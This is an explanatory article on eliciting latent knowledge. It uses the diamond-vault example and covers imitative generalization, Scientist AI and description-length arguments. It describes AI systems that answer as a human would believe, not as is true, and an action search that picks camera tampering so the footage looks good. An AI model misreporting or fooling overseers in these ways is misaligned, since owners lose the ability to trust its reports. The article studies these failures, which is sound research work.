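# Getting Honest Answers Out of a Predictive Model: World Models, Human Simulators and Shared Parameters

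## Predicting what will be observed and saying what is true

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict something observable, such as the next minute of footage from a security camera. To predict well, the model may have to represent facts that the footage never shows. The developer would like to ask about those facts, but she cannot see them either, so she has no direct way to check the answers or to train the model on correct ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example, a vault with a diamond in it, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

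A predictor is a model that developers train only to predict observations. Training compares each forecast with what the camera went on to record, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded footage more probable under the forecast. A language model that has had only its first round of training is also a predictor, with text in place of video, and its predictions can differ from the truth even on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking what happens if you break a mirror. A weak language model answers that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. If asked whether that is true, the advanced model may well reply that it is only a superstition (this follow-up is imagined). Both of the advanced model's replies are good predictions of how such texts continue.

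A broken instrument is a clearer example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on, and the system is told this. The best forecast of the next report is now "no wind", but the best answer to a question about the actual wind has to be based on how windy the place usually is or on the measurements that still work.

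### World models and latent variables

The world model is the part of the predictor that represents what is happening and how it produces the observations. Christiano (2021), in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes it as four objects:

- a set $S$ of trajectories, each one a complete history of events;
- a probability distribution $P$ over those trajectories, which covers both starting conditions (cars are probably on the road, fish in the ocean) and dynamics (most trajectories roughly obey Newton's laws);
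- a set $\Omega$ of possible observations, for example videos;
- a function $O$ that gives the observation each trajectory would produce.

To predict a video, such a model adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that would produce it. Given a video $\omega$, it works out what happened by keeping only the trajectories with $O(s) = \omega$ and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. No real network does this explicitly. The definition is an idealisation that makes the later arguments easier to state.

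A latent variable is a fact about the world that the observations depend on but do not show directly. Neptune's existence and position were once latent. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers inferred both from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which they could observe. Including an unseen planet in the model improved predictions of where Uranus would appear next. In September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle saw Neptune through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position, so these facts were no longer latent for him.

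Friedl and colleagues use Neptune to show that whether a variable is "latent" depends on the agent. On their account, a variable is observable for an agent at a decision if the agent has immediate access to it, and latent otherwise, so a telescope can make a latent variable observable. ELK is concerned with variables that are latent for the people asking the questions. The model may have extra sensors that make some of these variables observable to it, but it does not have to. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams both its camera picture and its LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human operator. The operator and the drone receive the same data, and the sizes and shapes of the objects around the drone are latent for both. But the operator cannot interpret the raw LiDAR points, so the drone's system may have far better estimates of those shapes.

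A predictor's training rewards only correct footage, but sometimes the predictor cannot forecast the footage well without representing latent variables. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of a camera, steals a diamond behind it and leaves, and the screen later rips. For some time before the rip, the footage looks normal. To forecast the rip, a model has to carry something corresponding to the screen through those frames.

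But if the screen never rips and nothing else ever reveals the theft, a model could predict the footage from the crude rule that this camera nearly always shows a diamond, without ever representing the theft. So accurate prediction in a single case is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of "knowledge", but their informal criteria address this problem. They look for a feature of the model's computation that robustly correlates with the hidden fact, where the correlation is a cause of the model's better predictions, both in general and on the input in question. They are interested in cases that meet all such criteria but where the model still gives a plainly wrong answer.

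### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them for her. The system's predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks one whose forecast footage a human would rate as good.

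The owner can follow some action sequences, but many are too complicated, and she can judge those only by the forecast footage. Some of them may let the diamond be taken and replaced with a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. In the footage, these look exactly as good as a successful defence. The search does not penalise them, and if real defence is harder than fakery, it will tend to find them instead.

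More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any fixed set of sensors, and partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to stay ahead of her own security system. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. A reliable "no" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even if she did not understand how the tampering works.

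### The same footage, two different beliefs

Some invented numbers show how far apart the owner and the predictor can be while they forecast the same picture. Before looking at the screen, the owner thinks the diamond is gone with probability 1%. She thinks that a missing diamond would still appear on camera with probability 0.1%, since that would take some clever trick, and that a diamond which is present always appears. The action sequence is gibberish to her, so it changes nothing. Then she sees a diamond on the screen. By Bayes' rule, her probability that it is gone becomes

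$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.001}{0.01 \times 0.001 + 0.99 \times 1} = \frac{0.00001}{0.99001} \approx \frac{1}{99{,}000}$$

or about 1 in 100,000.

The predictor has modelled the actions, which, say, open a hatch under the pedestal and then replace the live picture with a recording. It therefore assigns a 97% probability to the diamond being gone and, because the recording is a good one, a 99% probability to the screen still showing a diamond if it is gone. Its total probability of seeing a diamond is 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 1, or 99.03%, compared with the owner's 99.001%. Both expect to see a diamond with almost the same confidence, and when one appears on screen, the predictor's probability that the real diamond is gone stays at 97%.

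Nobody could tell these two states of belief apart by scoring them on this footage. The predictor would have learned its better model from other footage, for example where the hatch jammed halfway or the recording ended too early.

### The intended answerer and the human simulator

A question-answering policy is a rule that takes a question and the predictor's internal state and returns an answer. Two such policies matter for nearly everything that follows.

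The intended answerer translates the predictor's own knowledge into human language. This translation may be complicated, because the predictor and the human may describe the world with different variables (an ontology mismatch). The owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The intended answerer would then search the points for the diamond and return whichever of the owner's categories its location falls under.

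The human simulator predicts what a human labeller would say. It needs only the information in the predictor's state that the human would see: the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage. It then reproduces the inference a person would make from them.

In Christiano's notation the difference comes down to one object. Let $\text{Answer}(q, p)$ be the answer to question $q$ for someone whose beliefs about the world, in human terms, are the distribution $p$. Let plain letters stand for the human's world model and letters with a prime for the predictor's. Then

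$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big)$$

where $c$ is a correspondence that turns each trajectory in the predictor's terms into one in the human's terms. The human here is an idealised one who makes no slips of reasoning. Her answers go wrong only because her world model is poorer than the predictor's and the observation is misleading. When a hacked camera shows a cat that is not in the room, $c$ carries the predictor's "hacked camera" over to the human's "hacked camera". The human simulator in effect uses a different map, which goes from the predictor's trajectory to the video and from the video to whatever a person would conclude, and this map sends a hacked camera and a real cat alike to "real cat".

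For the vault, the two policies compare as follows, with the last row taken from the invented numbers above.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Intended answerer | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doors lock and the thief gives up | A diamond | Present | Present |
| A thief carries the diamond out in plain view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| The diamond drops through the hatch and a recording plays | A diamond | Gone, 97% | Present, 99.999% |

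The owner can give reliable answers for cases like those in the first two rows. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting them by letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. The two policies give the same answers on all of this data, so they get the same score. The owner needs help with cases like the third row, but she has no reliable answers to train on there. Friedl and colleagues have since proved, within their formal framework, that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee the honest outcome, even if all the feedback is correct.

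The intended answerer can be wrong, because it passes on the predictor's mistakes along with its knowledge. In 3% of cases like the last row, the diamond would still be there. The answerer also doesn't have to settle inherently unclear questions. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same diamond. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and want correct answers where anyone who understood what had happened would agree.

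### Heads, priors and description length

The obvious way to get answers out of a predictor is to add a head, a small output module that shares earlier computation with the predictor's other outputs. ARC's report describes the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then producing a video from the result. A second head can branch off after the first stage and produce answers instead of video. The report calls this head the reporter, and uses the same term for a separate network trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state.

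An appendix to the report illustrates this with a variational autoencoder, a standard kind of generative model. Its internal state is a list of numbers, $z$. One component predicts $z$ from the earlier footage and the actions. Another infers $z$ from those inputs and the later footage, and a third uses $z$ to predict the later footage. Training penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the later footage, and for any difference between the predicted and inferred $z$. The reporter receives a question and the inferred $z$, and a human scores its answer. The footage loss contains no term for the diamond. If $z$ encodes the diamond's location, it does so because that helps predict the footage. The reporter's parameters determine whether its answer draws on that part of $z$ or only on what the camera will show.

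Since the training answers fit both policies equally well, the outcome depends on which policy the training process favours to begin with. A prior is a probability assigned to each candidate before any data come in, and priors used in this area usually favour simple candidates. A candidate with prior probability $2^{-k}$ has a description length of $k$ bits. Suppose, again only for illustration, that once the world model is in place, the human simulator takes 20 further bits to describe and the intended answerer takes 30. Their prior probabilities are then about one in a million and one in a billion, so the human simulator starts out $2^{30-20} = 1{,}024$ times as probable. A million labelled clips on which both policies give the correct answer do not change that ratio. The description length of the world model, however large, does not affect it either, because both policies include the world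 model.

Bits are a stand-in for the vaguer fact that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, finds some solutions more readily than others. Gradient descent does not compute any of these probabilities. One reason to fear that the human simulator needs fewer bits is that a good predictor of a world with people in it may already contain a human model (a description of how people think and answer), which a head could reuse.

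Researchers have tried three broad approaches to getting the intended answerer anyway. The first is to build the world model from latent variables that people can read, which would make most of the translation unnecessary. The other two start from a predictor that nobody can read and try to single out the right translation, either by checking whether the answers to many questions are consistent with one another or by extracting answers directly from the predictor's internal state.

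## Building the world model from variables people can read (2020 onwards)

In 2020 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, introduced the problem using the example of a model that predicts very well what a person, Alice, will say next. To make these predictions, the model may represent what Alice is thinking. Developers can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check a description of her thoughts in the same way. Christiano called facts like what Alice is thinking "inaccessible information".

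Under Christiano's definition, a fact can be accessible in two ways. People may be able to check it themselves, even if only once during training, with the help of other accessible facts. Or it may come by transfer, meaning that the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets this one right. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow by accurately simulating physics might also forecast next month. He thought transfer was unlikely for Alice's thoughts, because a model can predict her words without the extra machinery needed to translate its representation of her mind into English. One reader pointed out to him that the definition leaves open how anyone would know that transfer had worked.

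Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, restated the problem using an example about planets. People who have machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately forecasts positions many days ahead. They can check every forecast by observing the planets. But they can't access whatever in the network plays the role of the law of gravitation, because their data doesn't include forces.

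Besides the wasted knowledge, Christiano worried that people would make bad decisions if they could ask their AI systems only about facts they can check. People care about inaccessible facts, such as how much money they really have as opposed to what the bank statement shows, and these facts are also useful for making decisions. He compared this to a company that makes every decision by A/B tests (trials of two versions against each other) on things it can easily measure. He expected such a company to ruin its code and use up its goodwill, because the tests measure neither. Meanwhile, another AI system might use everything it knows to pursue a goal that training can specify, such as total reward over fifty years. Things can go badly if any long-term goal is accessible, but for them to go well, people need access to one particular quantity, which is how well things are actually going.

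### Imitative generalization

About a month later, Christiano published a possible way around the problem, called "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) presented a simplified version and introduced the name that stuck.

Let $D$ be a set of questions $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$, and let $D'$ be a set of questions that matter but have no known answers, and that may be quite different from those in $D$. The usual approach is to fit a network to $D$ and run it on $D'$. Many networks fit $D$, and a prior that comes from the training procedure, and that nobody chose for its plausibility about the world, determines which one is selected.

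Imitative generalization uses networks only to imitate people, and leaves the step from $D$ to $D'$ to human judgement. It searches for a description $z$ of how the world works:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D} \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds $z$ before seeing $D$, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability she gives to answer $y_i$ if she assumes $z$ is true. Christiano's original formula uses a trained model for the second term, because paying people to judge every pair would be too expensive. The procedure is as follows.

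1. People judge how plausible various descriptions $z$ are, and how plausible various answers are if a given $z$ is true. They need not give numbers, since they can compare two candidates at a time.
2. Two networks learn to imitate these two kinds of judgement.
3. A search looks for the $z$ with the highest total score according to the networks. When it moves on to new descriptions, people judge some of those as well, and the networks train again.
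4. People receive $z^*$ and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in $D'$.
5. A network learns from those answers and handles the rest of $D'$.

Each network therefore works on the same kind of question it was trained on, but this only ensures good answers on average. A network could still give a disastrous answer once in ten million questions, and this might never happen during training. Christiano agreed with readers who raised this, and he considered it a separate problem that needs its own solution.

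In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of dog photos happens to stand on snow, but some huskies in the new photos stand on grass. The labellers know dogs in general but not the breeds. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose $D$ contains 20 huskies on snow and 80 other dogs on other ground, none of them tall and skinny. A labeller who applies a description assigns the correct label a probability of 95% if the description points to it and 5% if it points away.

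| Description $z$ | Plausibility to a person | $\log P_H(z)$ | Fit to the 100 photos | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −5.1 | −12.0 |
| A husky is any picture with a white lower half | 1 in 10 million | −16.1 | −5.1 | −21.2 |
| A husky is a tall, very skinny dog | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −64.0 | −70.9 |

The descriptions "wolf-like dog" and "white lower half" fit the photos equally well, so only the human prior separates them. A network might well rely on the white pixels, which are easy to detect. The human prior favours "wolf-like dog", and a labeller given that description will call a husky on grass a husky.

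The data can still outweigh her prior. If "husky" really did mean a snowy picture in this collection, each photo of a poodle on snow with that label would favour the snow description by 19 to 1. Her prior favours the wolf-like dog by 10,000 to 1, so four such photos would make the snow description more probable.

This is Bayes' rule with a person's prior. If each $z$ is a single hypothesis, $z^*$ is the most probable one given $D$. Christiano also wanted $z$ to express uncertainty, for instance that each carrier of a disease infects between two and three others. When it does, the first term becomes a penalty for how far $z$ departs from the person's prior, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the second term averages log-probabilities over the hypotheses that $z$ allows, the best $z$ is a full Bayesian update on $D$, which the person could never have made by reading $D$.

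For the vault, $x$ would be the earlier footage and the actions, and $y$ the later footage. A description that lets the owner forecast the footage well would have to include the hatch under the pedestal and the recording. She can then work out whether the diamond is still there. No network has to learn what the word "diamond" refers to, so it doesn't matter if the human simulator is easier to learn than the intended answerer. The network in step 5 is itself a human simulator, but it simulates a human who knows what is in $z$.

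### Descriptions too large to read

An accurate $z$ for anything as complex as the real world would be enormous. Christiano's first version allowed $z$ to be a text trillions of words long, which a network would produce piece by piece on request. Since no person could read it all, he proposed using amplification and debate. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the parts to many calls of a model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Here they would argue about what to predict for $x$ if everything in $z$ were true, quoting only the few passages that matter.

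But the helpers are networks too. They would be trained on the questions in $D$ and then have to help with those in $D'$, which seems to bring back the shift that the method was meant to avoid. Christiano replied that the helpers should already have practice with the passages of $z$ that people need for $D'$. People and their helpers also have to judge how plausible $z$ is as a whole, and a helper scores well on that task by pointing out any passage that only makes $z$ longer, so every passage should come up during training. By then, though, he was less hopeful about compressing so much into text. He expected $z$ to be about as large as the network's own weights and to look a lot like them.

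It is also hard to see how anyone could assign a probability to thousands of interacting claims at once. People may only have to judge whether a small change makes $z$ more or less plausible, which is much easier, but it is unclear whether many such judgments add up to a sensible prior over all the claims. The search is also difficult because text has no gradient to follow. One suggestion is to let people propose descriptions, train a model to imitate their proposals, and search among those.

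Barnes thought the biggest difficulty for a $z$ made of text was the limits of language. She imagined a blind person who has to label photos from written instructions. The text would have to lead him through the picture pixel by pixel, with calculations to find the edges. She suggested instead that $z$ could be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The blind labeller could then run the network, learn that the detectors for a fluffy coat and pointy ears are active, and conclude that the dog is a husky without understanding how the ear detector works.

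The notes may be false, though. Labeling a part of the network "husky detector" when it really detects snow works just as well on the training photos. Barnes relies on the human prior to catch the error. A person who sees that the supposed husky detector depends only on white ground, not on ears, tail or coat, should find the note implausible, but only if she understands enough of the detector's inputs. That seems realistic for dogs. Barnes was much less sure about a subject like protein folding, where people have no strong expectations about what the parts should look like.

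### When the best model is one that nobody can read

ARC's report presents a counterexample that applies even if all these practical difficulties can be solved. It introduces imitative generalization through a simpler idea, having AI systems do science faster and explain the results to people. The problem is that gradient descent might find a network that predicts how proteins fold with much less computation than any process of explanation would need to find out why they fold that way. Imitative generalization is supposed to close this gap by searching directly for the description that makes people's predictions best, instead of waiting for someone to discover it.

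But the best description may not include diamonds or robbers at all. ARC hoped the search would add to the owner's picture of the world, for example by telling her how transistors behave, while keeping her familiar concepts. In the worst case, it replaces the whole picture with one that predicts the footage better but in terms she has never used. She could then predict every frame by following the rules of $z$ and still not know whether the diamond was there.

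The human prior does not reliably prevent this. $P_H(z)$ enters the formula once, while every observation contributes to the fit. Suppose an unreadable description gives each second of footage a log-probability 0.01 higher than the best readable description does. Over a million seconds, its advantage in log-probability reaches 10,000, and the readable description scores higher only if people find it more than $e^{10{,}000}$ times as plausible. Forbidding unreadable descriptions would leave a developer with a weaker predictor than someone who allowed them, and ARC was looking for a method that costs only a little more than ordinary training.

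ARC thought people might still be able to make sense of the unreadable model, because they could recognise how it relates to ordinary things much faster than they could have discovered the model themselves. The report compares this to receiving the code that runs our universe and a computer to run it on. Once somebody found which parts of the simulation correspond to people and tables, the match might be obvious. But ARC wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, and did not have one. The approach therefore still faces the translation problem (an ontology mismatch) that readable variables were supposed to remove.

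### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a different system built on readable hypotheses, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model takes in observations and produces explanatory theories, with a probability for each. Its inference machine then combines the theories to estimate the probability that $Y$ is the answer to a question $X$. Both the theories and the questions are statements in natural or formal language, and the theories can refer to things nobody has observed.

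This resembles imitative generalization, except that no human rates how plausible the theories are. The prior might favour short descriptions, and a network learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from that prior and the data. The system therefore doesn't need to ask people, but it loses their sense of which theories are reasonable and, more importantly here, their understanding of the words.

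*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. Its central network estimates the probability of any statement in a given context, even if no one could observe whether the statement is true. Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. Measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true, but the network should give a very low probability to the separate statement that the Earth is accelerating upward.

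The same distinction separates the two policies in this problem. It makes "Would the owner write that the diamond is in the vault?" a different question from "Is the diamond in the vault?" If the network interprets both as intended, it will answer the first as the human simulator would and the second as the intended answerer would.

In most fields, the data rarely contain direct measurements of the facts, so the network must learn about them another way. Whenever a record has the form "source A wrote $X$", Bengio and colleagues require the system to include "$X$ is true" among the latent variables it uses to explain the record. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes further latent statements, and the central network supplies all the probabilities.

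Some more invented numbers show why this could teach the network something. Three laboratories report that a compound is toxic. Suppose the compound is toxic with probability 50%, and each laboratory publishes such a report with probability 60% if it is toxic and 10% if it is not. A model that treats the reports as unrelated events gives each one 35%, and gives all three together $0.35^3$, or 4.3%. A model with a latent variable for toxicity gives them

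$$0.5 \times 0.6^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.1085$$

or about 10.9%. Training therefore favours the model with the latent variable, even though no record ever measures toxicity. After the three reports, its probability that the compound is toxic is 99.5%.

Bengio and colleagues have so far listed requirements for contextualization but do not offer a finished algorithm. They would not start from an ordinary pre-trained language model, although they think fine-tuning one on contextualized data with their objective could provide useful evidence.

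### What makes a labelled variable mean its label

The toxicity calculation would come out the same if the latent variable meant "toxicologists believe that the compound is toxic". Three laboratories relying on the same faulty test would produce the same three reports even if the compound were not toxic. The reports therefore do not determine which of the two things the variable tracks, and neither does the label "the compound is toxic", which is only a string of words attached to it. This is less of a problem with a written $z$ in imitative generalization, because a person reads the sentence and applies it as she understands it. The problem recurs in Barnes's annotated network, as the mislabelled snow detector, and applies to every latent statement in Scientist AI.

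Bengio and colleagues answer that the model that compresses the data best would use one representation for both the latent fact and the content of what people claim, because the same words name both. That representation has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by many authors in many places. A variable with a different meaning might match some of these records, but it would need extra bits to account for the others. Bengio and colleagues also assume that facts will be central to the best explanations, because people's beliefs are mostly caused by the state of the world. For example, a single fact about a compound can explain what many unconnected sources write about it.

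This is a good argument for ordinary cases. If the compound is toxic, rats die, regulators act and factories install filters, and "toxicologists believe it" explains these events poorly unless toxicologists are usually right. The argument is weaker for the cases that make the vault difficult. If nobody ever discovers the thefts through the hatch, every camera record, owner's log entry and insurance report fits "the diamond looks present" as well as "the diamond is present". Attaching the sentence to the network's human model may also take very few bits. The correct meaning has an advantage only if similar sentences elsewhere in the data have had to match measured facts, and if the network carries that meaning over to the vault.

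Bengio and colleagues treat these assumptions as premises that need testing, and say that their design only partly solves ELK. The network might also contain beliefs that never appear as statements. Their safety argument does not depend on ruling this out. They argue that hidden beliefs could cause serious harm only through a long, coordinated series of wrong answers, which training is unlikely to produce by accident. This argument offers little reassurance to the vault's owner, who could lose the diamond because of a single wrong answer.

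The design does add pressure for consistency. Its network can answer a question directly, or it can average over latent statements, using its own probabilities throughout:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

The two results should agree, and the training objective penalises the network when its probabilities are inconsistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether current language models, which have had no such training, are already consistent in this way. Seven models received short sets of records, such as a news source's record of past reports, and had to judge a hidden variable that the records only hinted at, such as whether the source was careful. In separate calls, each model gave its probability for the final claim, for each state of the hidden variable, and for the claim given each state.

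GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from their own averages by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models were nearly consistent on the synthetic problems that stated every probability, which required only calculation. But DeepSeek still showed persistent inconsistencies across the wider set of problems that gave every number, which included chains of linked claims. Haiku and Gemini did worst on chains of linked claims that described the evidence in words like "usually". In every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate when they were further from the average, so the gap can be used to flag likely errors even when the correct answer is unknown.

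An inconsistency between a model's direct answer and its average over latent states does not show which of the two to trust. Where Gemini was inconsistent, the average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had a smaller error on average. Reasoning through explicit latent variables did not reliably improve the answers of models without special training.

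Potash's prompts also define what each hidden variable means, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network would settle on the right meaning by itself. Consistency doesn't guarantee the right meaning either. The vault owner's beliefs in the earlier example satisfy the equation exactly, because her probability of seeing a diamond on screen came from that sum. A network that read every sentence as "an observer of the footage would conclude that…" could be as consistent as she is and make the same mistake about the diamond.

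To separate the two meanings, developers need cases where people believed something false and somebody measured the truth, preferably cases close to the ones they want to ask about. They could also test how the variable affects the system's forecasts. If they set "the diamond is in the vault" to false while a recording is playing, the forecast for the camera should stay the same, but the forecast for a guard who walks in and looks at the pedestal should change. If neither forecast changes, some unlabelled part of the network represents the diamond's location, and the variable's label doesn't show what that part contains.

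## Why training on human answers can produce a model of the human (2021 to the 2026 proof)

When nobody can read a predictor's variables, developers can train a head on questions that people answer reliably. Christiano called this the naive training strategy, and in 2021 he set out to find where it would fail. In his example, developers train an AI system both to make money and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired 1,000 dollars into its owner's account. If the system buys a stock because it predicts a merger announcement, the owner wants to hear about the merger. If it predicts the merger because executives of the two companies have been negotiating for a month, she wants to hear about the negotiations too. She wants answers that draw on whatever knowledge improves its trading, not justifications of its trades.

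The labels can be quite good, because people can answer with hindsight. The model is given video up to a certain moment and has to answer questions about what happens next, while the labellers answer after it has happened. But even with hindsight, no labeller can supply the right answer about an event that nobody ever discovers. Suppose someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and never be found out. If the model predicts the blackmail, the intended answerer reports it, while the human simulator reports an ordinary day.

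### What the human simulator has in its favour

Both answerers contain the same world model and differ only in the last step. The human simulator has to find the part of the world model that represents what a labeller writes down, and copy it out. The intended answerer needs rules that connect words such as "blackmail" to whatever the model uses in place of such concepts. Natural language has many such rules, and most don't follow from the others. Christiano's illustrative figures are 1,000 bits to specify the human simulator and 10,000 to specify the intended answerer, which would make the human simulator $2^{9000}$ times as probable.

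Labelling errors also favour the human simulator, and would even if it were the more complicated of the two. In the version on Astral Codex Ten, a trainer gives a model a long list of true answers to imitate and a long list of false ones to avoid, but gets one wrong. The rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" then fits every label, while "tell the truth" fits all but one.

In a large enough dataset, even a small advantage of this kind determines which answerer training favours. As an invented example, suppose that the reverse of Christiano's figures holds, so the intended answerer takes 9,000 fewer bits to specify than the human simulator. Suppose also that each answerer gives 99% probability to the answer it predicts and 1% to the alternative. Each time the labeller makes a mistake that the human simulator predicts, the human simulator gains $\log_2(0.99/0.01) \approx 6.6$ bits. About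 1,360 such mistakes cancel the 9,000-bit difference. In a dataset of a million answers, that is an error rate of 0.14%.

Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator only when the model can foresee them. Christiano imagines a labeller who glances at a room and misses a chair hidden behind something, and people who check the video later and miss it too. The wrong label favours the human simulator if the model knows the chair is there and understands why people will say it isn't. The label doesn't favour it if the model is also unaware of the chair, or can't tell that people will overlook it.

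As a partial remedy, Christiano proposes having people compare pairs of answers and record a judgment only when they are confident that one answer is worse. Labellers who are unsure then do no harm, but confident mistakes still affect training. He also expects the basic worry to apply to any training objective, because a model could learn to predict what will score well, which differs from answering honestly wherever people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

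One of Christiano's readers pointed out that wording matters too. Most questions have many correct answers, and ordinary training on text rewards the one the labeller wrote. To predict her wording, a model probably needs to understand fairly well how she thinks. Training on comparisons between answers helps more here, because nobody has to rank two correct answers that differ only in phrasing.

### The case for expecting honest answers

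From years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano got the impression that many who are optimistic about alignment expect smart enough models to generalise in the intended way, given a suitable training strategy. Others have called this view "optimism about generalization".

There is a reasonable case that training on human answers could produce an honest model instead. If the labels are all correct, "answer as well as you can" looks like a simpler explanation of them than "work out what is happening, then work out how much of it a labeller would notice, then say what she would conclude". A system that trades on an expected merger already represents the merger, so the head can use that fact. Honest answers also score well in training, so gradient descent could find them. Christiano chose the figures of 1,000 and 10,000 bits to illustrate the argument rather than measuring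 them, and experiments on whether real networks copy their labellers' errors came later.

The difficulty depends largely on how far the model's concepts are from human ones. If the trading system contains something close to "merger", a short translation may be enough, and the optimists could well be right about mergers. If a model records only what occupies each point in space, the translation is long, and the human simulator can do without it. Many alignment researchers doubted that the naive strategy could be repaired at all. Christiano disagreed with them mainly about method. He wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem was hard before concluding that it was hard.

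### What each answerer costs once the world model exists

The argument from simplicity has a gap. A world model that includes people must already contain a lot of information about their language, and the intended answerer may be able to reuse that information instead of specifying it again. Evan Hubinger, who had worked on these ideas with Christiano, examined this possibility in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021).

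He assumes a model with a simple logical structure. A world model $W$ turns an input $x$ into a set of basic statements, a deduction step derives further statements from them, and a final function uses the results to answer a question $q$. The two answerers differ only in the final function:

- $f^+$, for the intended answerer, translates $q$ into a statement in the model's own terms, finds the answer among the deductions, and translates it back into natural language;
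- $f^-$, for the human simulator, treats $q$ as a mere string of characters, looks for a deduction of the form "a human asked $q$ about $x$ answers $a$", and outputs $a$.

Let $C(\cdot)$ be description length, and let $C(f \mid W)$ be the number of extra bits needed to specify $f$ when $W$ is already in place. The deduction step is short and common to both, so it can be left out:

$$C(M^+) \approx C(W) + C(f^+ \mid W), \qquad C(M^-) \approx C(W) + C(f^- \mid W)$$

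The intended answerer $f^+$ is at least as probable as the human simulator $f^-$ when $C(f^+ \mid W) \le C(f^- \mid W)$. Without $W$, $f^+$ would clearly be longer, because $f^-$ doesn't need to know what any word means. Given $W$, Hubinger thinks it very plausible that $f^+$ saves all of those extra bits by reusing the language in the human model. Even then the two would only be equally probable, and something else would have to favour the intended answerer.

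He also describes two kinds of human model for which the reuse fails. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 bits in $f^+$ are facts about language.

| How $W$ represents people | Intended answerer, given $W$ | Human simulator, given $W$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word meanings, kept apart from people's beliefs | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Rules that lead from what people see to what they say, mistakes included | 3,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
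| Neurons and their connections | 10,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

If the world model simulates people neuron by neuron, the simulated labeller will say "diamond" at the right moments, and the human simulator only has to read off what she says. But the simulation contains no explicit definition of "diamond" for $f^+$ to copy, so $f^+$ has to specify the whole definition itself.

A human model made of higher-level rules is easier to copy, but it includes people's mistakes, because it would predict people badly without them. One of the vault owner's rules is that a clear picture of a diamond means there is a diamond. If $f^+$ copies all her rules, it answers "present" while the recording plays and so becomes a human simulator. To stay honest, it has to separate the rules about what words mean from the rules about what to believe, which I have put at 2,000 extra bits.

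Human writing mixes meanings with mistaken beliefs throughout, so a model that learns about people from text may well resemble this second kind of human model more than the one in the table's top row.

The analysis also assumes that each question has one honest answer. A commenter on Hubinger's analysis objected that this holds for "How many chairs are in this room?" but not for advice on designing a chair. Countless things are true about chair design, and choosing the useful ones takes something close to a model of the person asking. Christiano replied that developers could first learn to draw out the model's beliefs on closed questions, then use those beliefs to judge open-ended answers, for example in a debate.

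### Hiding people from the model

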